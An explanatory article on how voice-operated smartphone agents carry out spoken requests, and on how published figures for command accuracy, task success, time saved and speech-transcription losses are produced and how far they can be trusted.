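# Success rates and time savings claimed for phone agents that take spoken commands, and how they are measured

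## How voice-operated phone agents work and what is claimed for them

A phone agent is a program that uses a language model to read a smartphone's screen and operate its apps, tapping, typing and scrolling until it has carried out a request. Many phone agents accept spoken requests, which suits people who are cooking or exercising, or who cannot easily use a touchscreen. If someone says "order a pizza", the agent opens a delivery app, searches for pizza, picks a restaurant and fills the basket.

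Researchers were automating phones well before language models could help. *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces the move from scripts, which took a lot of work to maintain and covered few tasks, to agents that work out the steps themselves. Such agents have now reached ordinary phones. In *The Intelligent OS*, McCullough (2026) announced a test version inside Google's Gemini app, and Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists "Order pizza for delivery" as a sample request.

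People who build phone agents tend to describe them by the percentages of commands understood, tasks finished and time saved. The meaning of these figures depends a good deal on how the program carries out a spoken request.

### From the request to the order

*GPTVoiceTasker* (Vu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an Android app of the same name that uses GPT-4 for each decision. GPT-4 was OpenAI's most advanced model when the app was built. The app is a convenient example because the paper reports all three kinds of percentage, and because one of the six tasks in its user study was to find a pizza shop in Uber Eats and complete the order, which takes ten steps.

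Before any of those steps, software turns the recorded speech into text, and the language model works from that text. *Talk2Agent* (2026), a set of spoken tests for agents on desktop computers and command lines, keeps the two parts separate by passing the voice interface's text unchanged to a fixed agent. If the software transcribes "order a pizza" as "order a pisa", the agent receives that error. A good language model will probably guess what the speaker meant, but in this setup it can't check the recording.

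Next the agent has to read the screen, commonly in one of two ways. One is to use the structured list of on-screen elements that Android keeps, partly to support tools for disabled users. GptVoiceTasker reads this list and collects each element's type (such as a button or text box), label, position and allowed actions. It discards elements that are empty, off the screen or hidden behind others. If an icon has no label, it uses the name that the app's developer gave the image file, such as "ic_search" for a magnifying glass. This method requires some trimming. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDroid*, another agent that reads the list, found that the raw text for a single screen averaged about 40,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Compressing the text reduced the average query to 339 tokens.

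The other way to read the screen is to take a screenshot. *VisionTasker* (Song, Bian and colleagues, 2024) does this because the list is often wrong or incomplete, since developers forget to label buttons and some apps expose almost nothing. The agent finds buttons and text in the image with vision models, groups them by layout and writes a plain-language description for the language model. On 161 icon-only buttons, a method using the list identified 63% correctly, and the screenshot method identified more than 80%.

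It is less clear whether the screenshot is worth the money. In *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 75 everyday tasks with the list alone and with the list plus a screenshot. Adding the screenshot raised successes from 20 to 24 with GPT-4o, and from 22 to 25 with o4-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It also multiplied the cost by about 25. Three or four extra successes out of 75 could easily be luck, and in roughly a third of all runs the agent could not access the app's interface at all, with or without the screenshot.

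To choose an action, GptVoiceTasker sends GPT-4 the request, the list of elements, the name of the app, a sentence or two on the steps so far, and some worked examples. Before sending these, it replaces addresses and phone numbers with neutral tags so that they do not leave the phone. It queries the model twice, first for the kind of action and then for the element to act on. On the front page of a delivery app, the answers might be "enter text" and "the search box". GptVoiceTasker then performs the action through the same Android service that supplied the list.

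After that, the agent checks the result. It waits for the page to load, watching for progress bars and network traffic, and compares the new screen with the old one. If nothing has changed, it tries again and reports the failed attempt to the model. After typing "pizza", it looks for the word in the text box. These checks are much better at catching a tap that did nothing than a tap on the wrong item. If the agent opens a sushi restaurant by mistake, the screen still changes as expected, so the error goes undetected unless the model detects it when choosing the next action.

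The cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete. Zhang and colleagues describe the same loop for their 2026 tests (observe, choose, act, reflect on progress). They checked all 300 runs by hand afterwards because the reflection step sometimes marked failures as successes. VisionTasker needed over 12 seconds per action on its developers' equipment, so a ten-step pizza order would take about two minutes even without mistakes.

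### Exploring a task and replaying it

The process described so far is GptVoiceTasker's first mode, which Vu and colleagues call exploration. It handles tasks the system has no record of, and it is expensive because every step requires new calls to GPT-4. The second mode is meant to avoid repeating those calls.

As people use an app, GptVoiceTasker builds a map of its pages and stores the actions that lead from one page to another. Suppose the user has ordered sushi before and now wants pizza. The program uses GPT-4 to identify which saved page the phone is showing and which one would best serve the request (here the search results). It computes the shortest route between them, replaces "sushi" with "pizza" in the stored actions, and replays them. If an action doesn't lead to the expected page, the program undoes it and looks for another route. If the map has no other route, it goes back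 to exploring the app.

The replay mode reached the right feature in 82.7% of 75 tests that used a reworded version of a saved command. When one detail of the command changed, such as from sushi to pizza, it succeeded in 72.0% of another 75 tests. Alarms did worst, with barely half of the changed commands succeeding, because asking for 7:30 instead of 7:00 requires choosing the minutes, a step missing from the saved route.

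The researchers obtained these numbers with maps prepared in advance. They walked through every screen of the apps to fill in the map before the test, and the phone in their user study came with maps already on it. Someone installing the program for the first time would have no maps. Even with them, replay saved participants an average of only 2.5 of the ten steps in the pizza task, so they still gave most of the order by voice, partly because some never realised that they could trigger a saved route.

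That was still an improvement on older voice control. Google's *Use Voice Access commands* lists set phrases such as "Scroll down" and "Go back", and participants in the GptVoiceTasker study who used Voice Access tried "press the three-dot icons" and "tap icon for options" before they found "tap option". Record-and-replay tools such as SUGILITE, from 2017, accept more loosely worded commands, but the user must first perform the task by hand so that the tool can copy it.

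### The published figures

Claims about phone agents come in three kinds. The first is accuracy on single commands or steps, which is the share of individual instructions or actions that the agent gets right, such as tapping the correct button on a given screen. For steps inside a longer task, this is called step accuracy. The second is task success rate, the share of whole tasks that the agent finishes correctly under a stated rule for what counts as finished. The third is time saved, which compares how long people take with the agent and with another method. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. An agent that gets nine steps in ten right may still finish none of its tasks, and one that finishes every task may take longer than a person tapping the screen.

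| Agent | Source | Year | What the figure counts | Cases | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GptVoiceTasker | Vu and colleagues | 2024 | Commands turned into exactly the right action on one screen | 278 commands from 31 people | 84.5% |
| GptVoiceTasker | Vu and colleagues | 2024 | Tasks that ended on the same screen as a human demonstration | 140 tasks | 85.7% |
| GptVoiceTasker | Vu and colleagues | 2024 | Cut in average time per task, against an earlier voice tool | 18 people, 108 timed tasks over three tools | 34.85% |
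| AutoDroid | Wen and colleagues | 2024 | Single actions that matched a human's action | The steps of 158 tasks in 13 apps | 90.9% |
| AutoDroid | Wen and colleagues | 2024 | Tasks in which every action matched | 158 tasks | 71.3% |
| VisionTasker | Song and colleagues | 2024 | Tasks finished on a real phone | 147 tasks in 42 apps | 76% |

The results in the table all come from papers published in 2024, so they don't show what phone agents can do today. GptVoiceTasker and AutoDroid's best runs used GPT-4 to make decisions, while VisionTasker used Ernie Bot, a Chinese model of the same period. Papers from 2026 still use most of the same testing methods.

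Vu and colleagues give three different figures for accuracy on commands: 84.5% in the abstract, 84.7% in the results table and "over 90%" in the introduction. Of the two exact figures, only 84.5% corresponds to a whole number of the 278 commands, namely 235.

The two figures for single decisions also measure different skills. The 278 commands came from people who were looking at one screen and said what they wanted done there. AutoDroid had only the overall request and had to work out the next action on every screen. A request like "order a pizza" specifies much less of the next action than a command like "tap the search button".

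### Recorded tests, live tests, baselines and step limits

AutoDroid's percentages come from a recorded test, in which no app is running. People first performed each task while software stored every screen and action. The agent then got the stored screens one after another and chose an action for each, and the score is the share of choices that matched the human's. A recorded test is easy to run and can be repeated exactly, but there is often more than one way to do a task. If the human in the recording added a contact by entering the name first, an agent that starts with the phone number is marked wrong. Wen and colleagues therefore say that their true completion rate may be higher than 71.3%.

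In a live test the agent operates running apps on a real or simulated phone, and its mistakes affect the next screen. VisionTasker's 76% is a live result from a Huawei handset. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used live test with 116 tasks across 20 apps, and the best agent tried at its launch completed 30.6% of them. GptVoiceTasker reported 85.7% in the same year, but the agents, tasks and rules all differed, so comparing the two figures does not show which agent was better. The 85.7% comes from a test somewhere between live and recorded. The agent chose its own route through the task, but the researchers compared the screen where it stopped with the last screen of a stored demonstration. Some papers use other terms for the distinction, such as *ElderBench* (2026), a set of phone tasks drawn from older adults' requests, which uses "offline" for recorded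 tests and "online" for live ones.

A baseline is the system, person or method with which an agent is compared, and it is often more informative than the headline number. GptVoiceTasker succeeded on 120 of 140 tasks, while an earlier method that also ran on GPT-4 succeeded on 79. Since both used the same model, the difference has to come from what the researchers built around it. VisionTasker finished 76% of its 147 tasks, which looks better when compared with the 87% finished by twelve people who tried the same tasks.

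The step limit is the number of actions an agent may take before the attempt counts as failed. Without one, an agent that is stuck could tap the same button forever. There is no standard limit. Zhang and colleagues stopped every run after 10 steps, while Vu and colleagues allowed three more steps than the human demonstration had used. AndroidWorld allows more steps for harder tasks. According to *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026), its default limit is ten times the task's complexity rating, rounded down, so a task rated 2 gets 20 steps. An agent could complete the ten-step pizza order under a limit of 10 only if it made no wrong taps, but three extra steps would allow for a detour. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 7 of the 75 runs of o4-mini with screenshots failed because they ran out of steps.

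Checking any of these figures means retracing the work that produced it, roughly in order. Somebody first chose the tasks and worded the commands, and every later result depends on those choices. Software then converted the speech to text, with some errors. Scoring starts with single commands and steps and moves on to whole tasks, for which somebody has to define "finished". The score needs a baseline, repeated runs and a margin of error before it can support a comparison. Measuring time savings requires a study with people. Results tend to change again when real users try the agent on real phones, and only after that is it possible to judge how strong a claim a published percentage supports.

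## Choosing the tasks and the wording of the commands

Anyone testing a phone agent first has to choose the apps and the length of the tasks, and either write the requests themselves or collect written or spoken ones from other people. Some of these choices can change the same agent's success rate by more than twenty percentage points.

### Apps and task length

Ordering a pizza is awkward to use as a test because the agent needs an account, an address and a way to pay, the menu may change overnight, and every success costs money. For AndroidWorld, the live test with 116 tasks in 20 apps, Rawles and colleagues avoided these problems by using only apps that need no login and keep their data on the phone. These were open-source apps, such as a simple calendar and a notes app, and apps built into Android, such as Settings and Contacts. They installed fixed versions and reset the phone's clock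 to the same minute in October 2023 before each task. Other researchers can therefore repeat the test under the same conditions, but it includes no shopping tasks.

In *MobileWorld*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) restored some of the missing kinds of app by running substitutes on their own servers. These include Mattermost, an open-source equivalent of the workplace chat app Slack; Mastodon, which resembles X; and a shopping app. Their test has 201 tasks, also in 20 apps. The annotators were told to write hard tasks, for example by joining several goals into one request or by making the agent remember something from an earlier screen. As a result, 62.2% of the tasks involve more than one app, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld, and an agent running on GPT-5 took an average of 27.8 steps per task, compared with 14.3 in AndroidWorld.

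Kong and colleagues report that the best agents had passed 90% on AndroidWorld by late 2025, while their own best agent finished 51.7% of the MobileWorld tasks. Much of the gap probably comes from the tasks, since MobileWorld's annotators were trying to write ones that agents would fail, but the two figures also come from different agents, which may explain some of it.

The length of a request is a poor guide to the length of the task. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which describes a phone agent from the Chinese phone maker vivo, gives the example "Book me a ticket", which can take more than ten steps. To estimate task length for their own test, the engineers at vivo AI Lab have a language model walk through the likely route for each request, and experts then correct its estimate.

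### Who writes the requests

AndroidWorld builds its requests from 116 templates. The template for a calendar event names the app and has blanks for the year, month, day, hour, title, description and duration. Software fills the blanks with random values before each run, so the templates can produce millions of different requests.

The details filled into each request affect an agent's score. When Rawles and colleagues ran the whole of AndroidWorld three times with different random details, the same GPT-4 Turbo agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. They then tried a smaller group of tasks 20 times each. The agent never completed some of these tasks when the details stayed the same, but it completed several of those fairly often when the details changed between attempts. A test with one fixed version of each request would have shown the agent as incapable of them. However, AndroidWorld varies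 only the details and not the wording around them. Its requests for an appointment always list the fields in order, which people seldom do when they ask for one.

Tasks can also come from human demonstrations. The largest collection, Google's *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023), contains 715,142 recordings of people operating a simulated phone and covers 30,378 different instructions. A test based on recordings can take its correct answers from a collection like this.

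The researchers wrote some of the instructions, took others from Google's help pages for its Pixel phones and had a language model generate more, so most did not come from phone users. Paid workers then got an instruction at random and carried it out with a mouse and keyboard, imagining that a friend had asked them to do it on the friend's phone. The workers supplied some wording afterwards, when they watched recordings and labelled short stretches with what had happened, such as "add item to cart". The researchers told them to avoid words like "click" and "tap", so the labels describe results rather than button presses.

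About 87% of the recordings in Android in the Wild (625,542) show people following just 306 instructions for Google apps such as Gmail and Photos. But about 95% of the instructions belong to two groups that consist entirely or mostly of web shopping. A random sample of recordings would therefore mainly test Google apps, while a random sample of instructions would mainly test shopping. Android in the Wild scores each of its five groups separately and averages the results, which is reasonable, but it gives the 306 Google instructions as much weight as 13,473 shopping ones.

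### Requests from older people

The remaining option is to ask people what they want from a phone agent and keep their words. The *ElderBench* researchers, from Fudan University in Shanghai, interviewed 28 people aged 59 to 84, 20 of them women. Their smartphone experience ranged from one year to more than ten. The interviewers asked what each person used the phone for, explained what a phone agent is, and then asked where one could help, especially with things the person found difficult or confusing. They offered no list of tasks and no sample commands, so that nobody would copy the style of an example. They collected 251 requests and removed two that no agent could have carried out, leaving 249.

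The researchers compared the older people's requests with ordinary test wording, using MobileWorld's 201 requests translated into the same language. The older people's requests averaged 16 characters and 1.3 verbs, compared with 88 characters and 2.8 verbs for MobileWorld's. Nearly half of the older people's requests (47.8%) either left out words that the command needed or described a situation without asking for anything.

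A language model sorted the requests by type, and people checked the results. Only 44 of the 249 (17.7%) were clear and explicit. The largest group, 38.2%, had a clear goal but lacked a necessary detail. Another 19.3% were indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it", which an agent has to interpret as a request to raise the volume. In 12.9% the speaker referred to something on the screen, as in "Add this number to the blacklist", and 12.1% contained hesitations, repetitions or corrections. MobileWorld had no requests of the last three types.

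Age can't be assumed to explain all of this difference, because MobileWorld's annotators were deliberately writing long, multi-app tasks, which take more words to specify. The researchers also had no younger group to compare with, so people of 30 might well talk to a phone agent in much the same way. The participants all spoke Chinese. Still, the comparison shows that requests collected in conversation look very different from requests written for a test, even before any transcription errors.

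The researchers gave the 249 requests as text to nine language models and specialised phone agents. Each attempt ended after 25 actions or 120 seconds, and the agent could not ask questions. Google's Gemini-3-Flash did best, completing 49.8% of the tasks, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus with 47.4% and a specialised agent, GUI-Owl-1.5, with 45.4%. The weakest, Qwen3-VL-Flash, completed 22.9%. The Flash models are fast, cheap versions, so a stronger model might well pass 50%.

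### Rewriting the requests

Scores like these could mean that agents misunderstand the way people talk, or that the tasks are hard however they are worded. To separate the two, *ElderBench* took 100 of the requests, keeping each type in proportion, and rewrote them as short, explicit commands with the same goals. The researchers checked every rewrite by hand and revised 10. They then ran Qwen3-VL-Flash and AutoGLM, a specialised phone agent, on both versions with the same apps, starting conditions and scoring.

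| Type of request | Tasks | AutoGLM, original | AutoGLM, rewritten | Qwen3-VL-Flash, original | Qwen3-VL-Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and explicit | 18 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Hesitation or correction | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Indirect | 19 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Refers to "this" or "that" | 13 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Missing a detail | 38 | 16 | 23 | 10 | 18 |
| All | 100 | 37 | 61 | 23 | 46 |

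AutoGLM went from 37 successes to 61 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from 23 to 46. The researchers checked both gains with McNemar's test, which suits experiments that try the same cases twice. The test uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. If the wording made no difference, about as many tasks should switch from success to failure as from failure to success.

The published figures give only the net change. AutoGLM's gain of 24 could mean, for example, that 28 tasks switched to success and 4 to failure. If a fair coin decided each of those 32 switches, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 50,000 tries. The actual test gave a probability below one in 1,000 for both systems.

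The researchers also calculated a confidence interval for each gain by repeatedly drawing 100 pairs at random from the results, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the gain varied. The intervals ran from 14 to 34 percentage points for AutoGLM and from 12 to 34 for Qwen3-VL-Flash. The wording clearly matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

It is hard to say exactly what the rewriting fixed. With each system, four more of the 18 "clear and explicit" requests succeeded after rewriting, although these supposedly had little wrong with them. With so few tasks this could be luck, or the rewritten commands may have been easier in some way that the categories don't capture. The original requests in the largest group lacked a detail. Whoever made them explicit probably had to decide what the detail was, and so gave the agent information that the speaker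 hadn't. Some of the gain from 16 to 23 may come from this added information rather than from tidier language.

Wording also explains only some of the failures. After the rewriting, AutoGLM still failed 39 of the 100 tasks and Qwen3-VL-Flash failed 54. The researchers attributed 36 of AutoGLM's 63 failures on the live tasks, all with the original wording, to misreading the request or attempting something the agent could not do. In some, it treated the complaint about quiet sound as a question to answer. Another 21 came from poor planning or losing track of progress, and only two from mistakes in finding or tapping something on the screen.

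A short command may work as well as a long one if it still tells the agent what the person wants. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of eleven models that operate software through its screen, compared detailed and concise instructions across 1,859 pairs of runs. The agents succeeded 639 times with detailed instructions and 655 times with concise ones, a difference too small to mean anything. They did follow the expected route more closely with detailed instructions, by about three percentage points.

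### Requests with something missing

*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle requests with missing information. It has 240 tasks in 25 apps, built from a fixed list of what the user wants, with requests worded at four levels of clarity. For example, a user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal from McDonald's with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. The "detailed" request includes all of that and the screens to go through. The "standard" request keeps the wishes but leaves out most of the directions. The "incomplete" request is "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app", and the "ambiguous" one is "Order a hamburger meal."

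A language model plays the user. It has the full list of wishes and answers if the agent asks about something the request left out. AutoGLM, which could not ask questions in the version tested, completed 65.2% of the detailed tasks and none of the ambiguous ones. Fairy, which can ask, scored 26.2% on the incomplete tasks. When Sun and colleagues switched off questions and reran the incomplete tasks that Fairy had completed, it failed them all.

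That last result is less dramatic than it sounds. The experiment only repeated tasks that Fairy had already completed, so the score could only fall. More importantly, the hidden preferences always differ from the app's default settings. If the default drink is a normal Coke, the imaginary customer wants Coke Zero. This stops an agent from succeeding by luck, which is sensible in a test of whether agents ask questions. But in real life, many people who order a meal without mentioning the drink will be happy with whatever comes with it. So AmbiBench is good evidence that agents often fail to ask, but it can't show how often a vague request would end badly in everyday use.

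MobileWorld has 45 similar tasks. The annotators wrote a complete request and then removed something essential, such as Kevin's address from "Send an email to Kevin". They also checked that the address wasn't stored anywhere on the phone. In one failure that Kong and colleagues describe, the user asked for the driving distance from their hometown to Tianjin, and the agent assumed the hometown was Shanghai. GPT-5 completed 62.2% of these tasks and asked an average of 1.1 questions per task, while Gemini-3-Pro completed 24.4% and asked an average of 0.4.

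In some tests, the agent can't ask the user for a missing detail. *MemU-Bench* (2026) has 118 vague requests, and the agent must find the missing detail in a record of the user's earlier activity on the phone. ElderBench also gives the agent nobody to ask, although 38% of its requests lack a detail. An agent that stopped to check which contact the person meant would do well in MobileWorld but fail in ElderBench.

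### Imitating the way people talk

Interviews are slow, and companies that train phone agents need far more requests than 28 people can supply, so vivo AI Lab has a language model write them at three levels. The first spells out each step, such as tapping Settings, then the offline packs, then the download button for English. The second states the goal, such as "Go download an English offline translation pack." The third imitates loose speech, such as "Get me that one that works without internet", or a speaker who starts asking for the English pack, then says "wait no, I want the Japanese one!"

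The model also imitates eight types of user. The programmer's version is "English offline pack. Download." The senior citizen's is a worried ramble about the internet cutting out, a style vivo AI Lab labels "Rambling / anxious". But in ElderBench, more than three quarters of the requests from actual older people were under 20 characters long, and the common difficulty was that they said too little. A language model asked to imitate a type of person may well produce the stereotype.

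A second model then adds pauses, abbreviations and other marks of casual speech. vivo AI Lab uses the three levels to vary the training data but doesn't break down its agent's success by level, so the report doesn't show how much colloquial wording lowers the agent's success rate.

### How the mix of tasks moves the score

A success rate over a whole test is an average weighted by how many tasks of each kind the researchers included. The tasks in *ElderBench*, for example, come in two parts. The researchers ran 130 tasks live in 15 apps, and a model judged whether each one succeeded. They used recorded tests for the other 119, which were in five apps for payment, messaging, maps, shopping and travel, because running them live would have involved private data or content that keeps changing.

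Gemini-3-Flash completed 91 of the 130 live tasks (70.0%) and 33 of the 119 recorded ones (27.7%). Together that is 124 out of 249, or 49.8%. Suppose the researchers had collected 200 live tasks and 49 recorded ones, and that the extra live tasks were about as hard as the existing ones. The calculation would be:

(200 × 70.0% + 49 × 27.7%) / 249 ≈ 61.7%

The model gains 12 points without getting any better at anything. The same calculation for other systems changes the order as well.

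| System | Live tasks | Recorded tasks | Overall, actual mix (130 and 119) | Overall, 200 and 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.0% | 27.7% | 49.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 76.2% | 16.0% | 47.4% | 64.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 68.5% | 20.2% | 45.4% | 59.0% |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | 50.8% | 31.1% | 41.4% | 46.9% |
| AutoGLM | 51.5% | 20.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% |

Qwen3-VL-Plus overtakes Gemini-3-Flash once live tasks make up about 66% of the total. In the actual test they make up 52%, a share based on which apps were practical to run live, not on how often older people need each kind of help. The statement that no system reached 50% also depends on the mix of tasks, since three of the five systems in the table would pass 50% with a different mix.

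The type of task can matter even within one test. For AutoGLM, the researchers found a correlation of +0.26 between success and requests to look something up, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for longer requests (−0.16) and requests with words left out (−0.15) were weaker and negative. All three are weak, but adding more lookup questions would probably have raised the score.

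In MobileWorld, too, the mix of tasks affected which model scored higher. Gemini-3-Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5 on the 116 ordinary tasks, by 55.6% to 54.0%. Over the whole test it was behind, by 46.3% to 51.7%, mainly because of the 45 tasks that required the agent to ask the user a question.

Recalculating the average is also a quick way to check a published table. MobileWorld's remaining 40 tasks involve outside tools, such as a map service that the agent can query directly, and GPT-5's published success rate on these was 51.6%. Weighting its three category rates by the number of tasks in each (116, 45 and 40) gives 55.4%, not the published overall rate of 51.7%. Also, 51.6% of 40 is not a whole number of tasks, though 16 out of 31 would fit. The category rates probably leave out some tasks that count towards the overall rate.

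One way to handle the mix of tasks is to set it openly. vivo AI Lab's test of 150 requests in 40 apps has quotas for type of app, length of route and how explicit the request is. Nearly 40% of the requests involve a point where the agent should stop and consult the user, and some are requests it should refuse. PhoneBuddy, a small open model, scored 83.2% on AndroidWorld and 39.0% on this test, while vivo's own agent scored 84.9% and 87.4%. The quotas make it possible to see where such a difference comes from, but vivo AI Lab based them partly on its earlier models' mistakes and trained its agent for the behaviour that scores well on the test, which put the other models at a disadvantage.

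## Measuring what is lost between speech and text

All the agents in the previous section received their requests as text, even the requests that older people had made aloud in interviews. Much of the evidence on agents built for spoken commands also comes from tests with text. Vu and colleagues built GptVoiceTasker for people to talk to, but its 85.7% task success rate comes from 140 written instructions. The commands for the 150 replay tests were also written, with help from the paraphrasing program Quillbot.

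Only two of Vu and colleagues' experiments involved a human voice. For one, they recorded the 278 single-screen commands behind the 84.5% figure, but they don't report what software turned the recordings into text or how many words it got wrong. In the other, the user study, 18 people spoke to a working phone. Network delays slowed them down, and wrongly transcribed words would have too, but the published times don't separate the two. One participant suggested showing the recognised words on the screen so that users could check them.

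To test the speech step, a researcher can give the same agent the same requests as both text and audio, keeping everything else the same. The difference between the two success rates is the loss from using speech. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same method for background noise, comparing an original recording with a degraded copy. A low score on noisy audio alone doesn't show that noise caused the failures, because the agent might have failed without it.

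### Word error rate

The usual measure of transcription is much cheaper, since it needs no agent at all. Software lines up the transcription with the words the person actually said and counts the differences:

word error rate = (words changed + words dropped + words added) / words actually said

Suppose someone says "Set an alarm for seven fifteen", which is six words.

| Transcription | Errors | Word error rate | Result |
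|---|---|---|---|
| set an alarm for seven fifty | 1 changed | 17% | Alarm at the wrong time |
| please set alarm for seven fifteen | 1 added, 1 dropped | 33% | Correct alarm |
| set an alarm for 7 15 | 2 changed | 33% | Correct alarm |

The transcription with the lowest word error rate is the only one that ruins the task.

Whether the last row contains any errors depends on how researchers clean up the two texts before counting. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) removes capitals and punctuation but leaves digits alone, so "7" doesn't match "seven". *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of Turkish speech recognition, spells out digits first, which would give the row a word error rate of zero. Two published rates are therefore hard to compare unless both papers state their rules.

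### Which errors matter

Wang and colleagues measured how much transcription errors reduce an agent's accuracy. They gave a language model 594 requests. For each one, it had to either make a tool call, a structured instruction that other software can carry out (such as setting a thermostat to 22), or decide that no call was needed. With perfect transcriptions, the model got 82.3% right. With transcriptions from three speech recognition programs, which got between one word in 16 and one word in 12 wrong, it got between 71.9% and 74.9% right.

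One experiment tested which words did the damage by making a single change to perfect transcriptions of 210 requests, with a separate version for each kind of word. For example, one version of a request might have "the" replaced by "a" and another might have "22" replaced by "32", but both have the same word error rate.

| What the change affected | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became correct | Net loss (points) |
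|---|---|---|---|
| A negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 |
| A number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 |
| A name | 40 | 4 | 17.1 |
| A word showing what the user wants done | 30 | 4 | 12.4 |
| Another detail the call needs | 24 | 4 | 9.5 |
| A small grammatical word | 8 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Anything else | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |

For numbers, the net loss is (51 − 5) / 210, or 21.9 points, about eight times the loss for small grammatical words. The models in this experiment had only 7 and 8 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably recover from more of the errors, but no model can work out from "seven fifty" alone that the person said "seven fifteen".

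Speech recognisers often get the most important words wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that errors in customer-service conversations for telecom and retail companies fell mainly on names, numbers, web addresses and email addresses. Sometimes the system couldn't recover even after the caller had spelled out a name. Requests to a phone agent often include the same kinds of detail, such as contacts, street addresses and times.

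An agent can catch some of these errors by asking. Ivry and colleagues give the example of a person sending a package to fifteen Oak Street when noise turns "fifteen" into "fifty". If the agent asks for the number again, the package goes to the right place after one more exchange. If it places the wrong order, cancels it and places the right one, they count the task as a failure, although the final order is correct. This seems sensible for a phone agent too, since a person can't always cancel a payment or unsend a message.

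### Talk2Agent

*Talk2Agent*, from September 2026, measures how the speech step affects whole tasks, using recordings of real people. The tasks come from two existing tests, with 351 from OSWorld that use a desktop computer with windows and menus, and 60 longer ones from WildClawBench that the agent carries out by typing commands.

People don't speak the way these tasks are written, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one as a script to read aloud, with file names and symbols put into words. Human reviewers checked that the scripts kept the original meaning. Ten speakers recorded every WildClawBench task. For OSWorld, the researchers recruited 98 people online and collected five recordings of each task. The speakers used ordinary phone or computer microphones. Those recording WildClawBench worked in quiet rooms and repeated any recording that was incomplete or unclear. Together, the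 2,355 recordings last 31.82 hours. The median OSWorld recording lasts about 12 seconds and the median WildClawBench recording nearly two minutes.

The same agent then received each recogniser's text unchanged. The table gives average OSWorld scores for two agents, one running on Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash and the other on the small open model Qwen-3.5-9B.

| Input | Gemini agent | Qwen agent |
|---|---|---|
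| Written text | 61.8% | 41.7% |
| Audio straight to Gemini | 58.9% | not tested |
| Transcription by GPT-4o | 58.5% | not tested |
| Transcription by Parakeet | 56.3% | 36.7% |
| Transcription by Whisper | 56.1% | not tested |
| Transcription by a Qwen recogniser | 55.4% | not tested |

Speech lowered the Gemini agent's score by 2.9 to 6.3 points. Scores varied by only one or two points between sets of recordings, so the loss is real, but the order of the last three recognisers could easily be due to chance. The Parakeet recogniser lowered the Gemini agent's score by 9% and the Qwen agent's by 12%, which may mean that a weaker agent is worse at guessing what a garbled request meant.

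Some of the loss may come from differences between the scripts and the written tasks rather than from speech. The OSWorld results don't include a run with the scripts as text, but the WildClawBench results do. There, the agent (GPT-5.6-Luna) scored 40.8% with the original text and 36.4% with the scripts as text.

The WildClawBench task scores use synthetic speech generated from the scripts instead of the human recordings, because running the agent on all ten recordings of each task would have cost ten times as much. The score depended heavily on the speech recogniser, at 24.2% with Parakeet and 40.8% with Gemini. The agent scored higher with Gemini's transcriptions than with the original scripts, perhaps because Gemini turned spelled-out file paths back into their normal form. The difference may also be partly chance, since the average for the scripts varied by several points between rounds.

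The researchers also tried giving the recogniser a list of terms from the files on the computer, and having GPT-5.4 correct the transcription using the same kind of context. Neither helped consistently. With Parakeet, correction raised the score from 40.6% to 52.5% on 15 tasks that involved a lot of local files, but only from 22.6% to 22.7% on all 50 tasks in that analysis. The average on the other 35 tasks must therefore have fallen by about five points. Either the corrections damaged those requests or the scores are too noisy to show a difference of this size.

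### Counting the details that survive

Since running the agents is slow and expensive, the Talk2Agent researchers also looked for a better substitute than word error rate. They took each task's grading rule and listed the details in the request that the rule depends on. This gave 549 details for the 60 tasks, about nine per task. A language model then compared the list with the transcription and marked each detail as kept, changed, missing or unclear. Finally, they calculated the score that the original grading rule would give to an agent that got all the surviving details right and nothing else:

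retained information = (score with the kept details − baseline) / (score with all details − baseline)

The baseline is the score an agent would get for conditions that speech can't affect, with none of the details right.

Suppose the request is "Set a weekday alarm for seven fifteen called gym", and the baseline is zero. Under the rule, the score is 0 if the time is wrong. If the time is right, the score is 0.5, plus 0.3 for the right days and 0.2 for the right name. If the recogniser writes "Jim" instead of "gym", the retained information is 0.8. If it writes "fifty" instead of "fifteen", the retained information is 0, although the days and the name are correct. The word error rate is 11% in both cases.

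The study compared several measures with the agent's actual scores on 50 tasks, each in ten versions. Two versions were text, and the other eight were transcriptions by Parakeet or Gemini with different kinds of help.

| Measure | Correlation across 500 task results | Correlation across the ten version averages |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (reversed, so that higher is better) | 0.220 | 0.514 |
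| Best existing alternative | 0.286 | 0.916 |
| Share of details kept, all counted equally | 0.349 | 0.895 |
| Retained information, using the grading rule | 0.466 | 0.870 |

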